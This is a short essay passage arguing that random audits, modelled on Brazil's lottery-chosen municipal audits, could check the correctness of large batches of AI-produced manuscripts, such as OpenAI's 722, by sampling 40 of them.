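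There is some evidence from outside science that random audits deter misconduct. Brazil's federal government used public lotteries to choose which towns' accounts to audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, mostly because officials came to expect legal consequences. That is a modest gain. Journals can't prosecute anyone, so random checks in science would probably need other penalties that authors care about, such as a public notice or a temporary ban on submissions.

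Random checks wouldn't protect a reader who relies on one untested paper, so high-stakes results would still need their own checks. But random checks could work even where a company won't slow down. A team the size of First Proof's, which judged 39 solutions, could pick 40 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts at random and study them properly. If all 40 were correct, the team could be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of the 722 were wrong.
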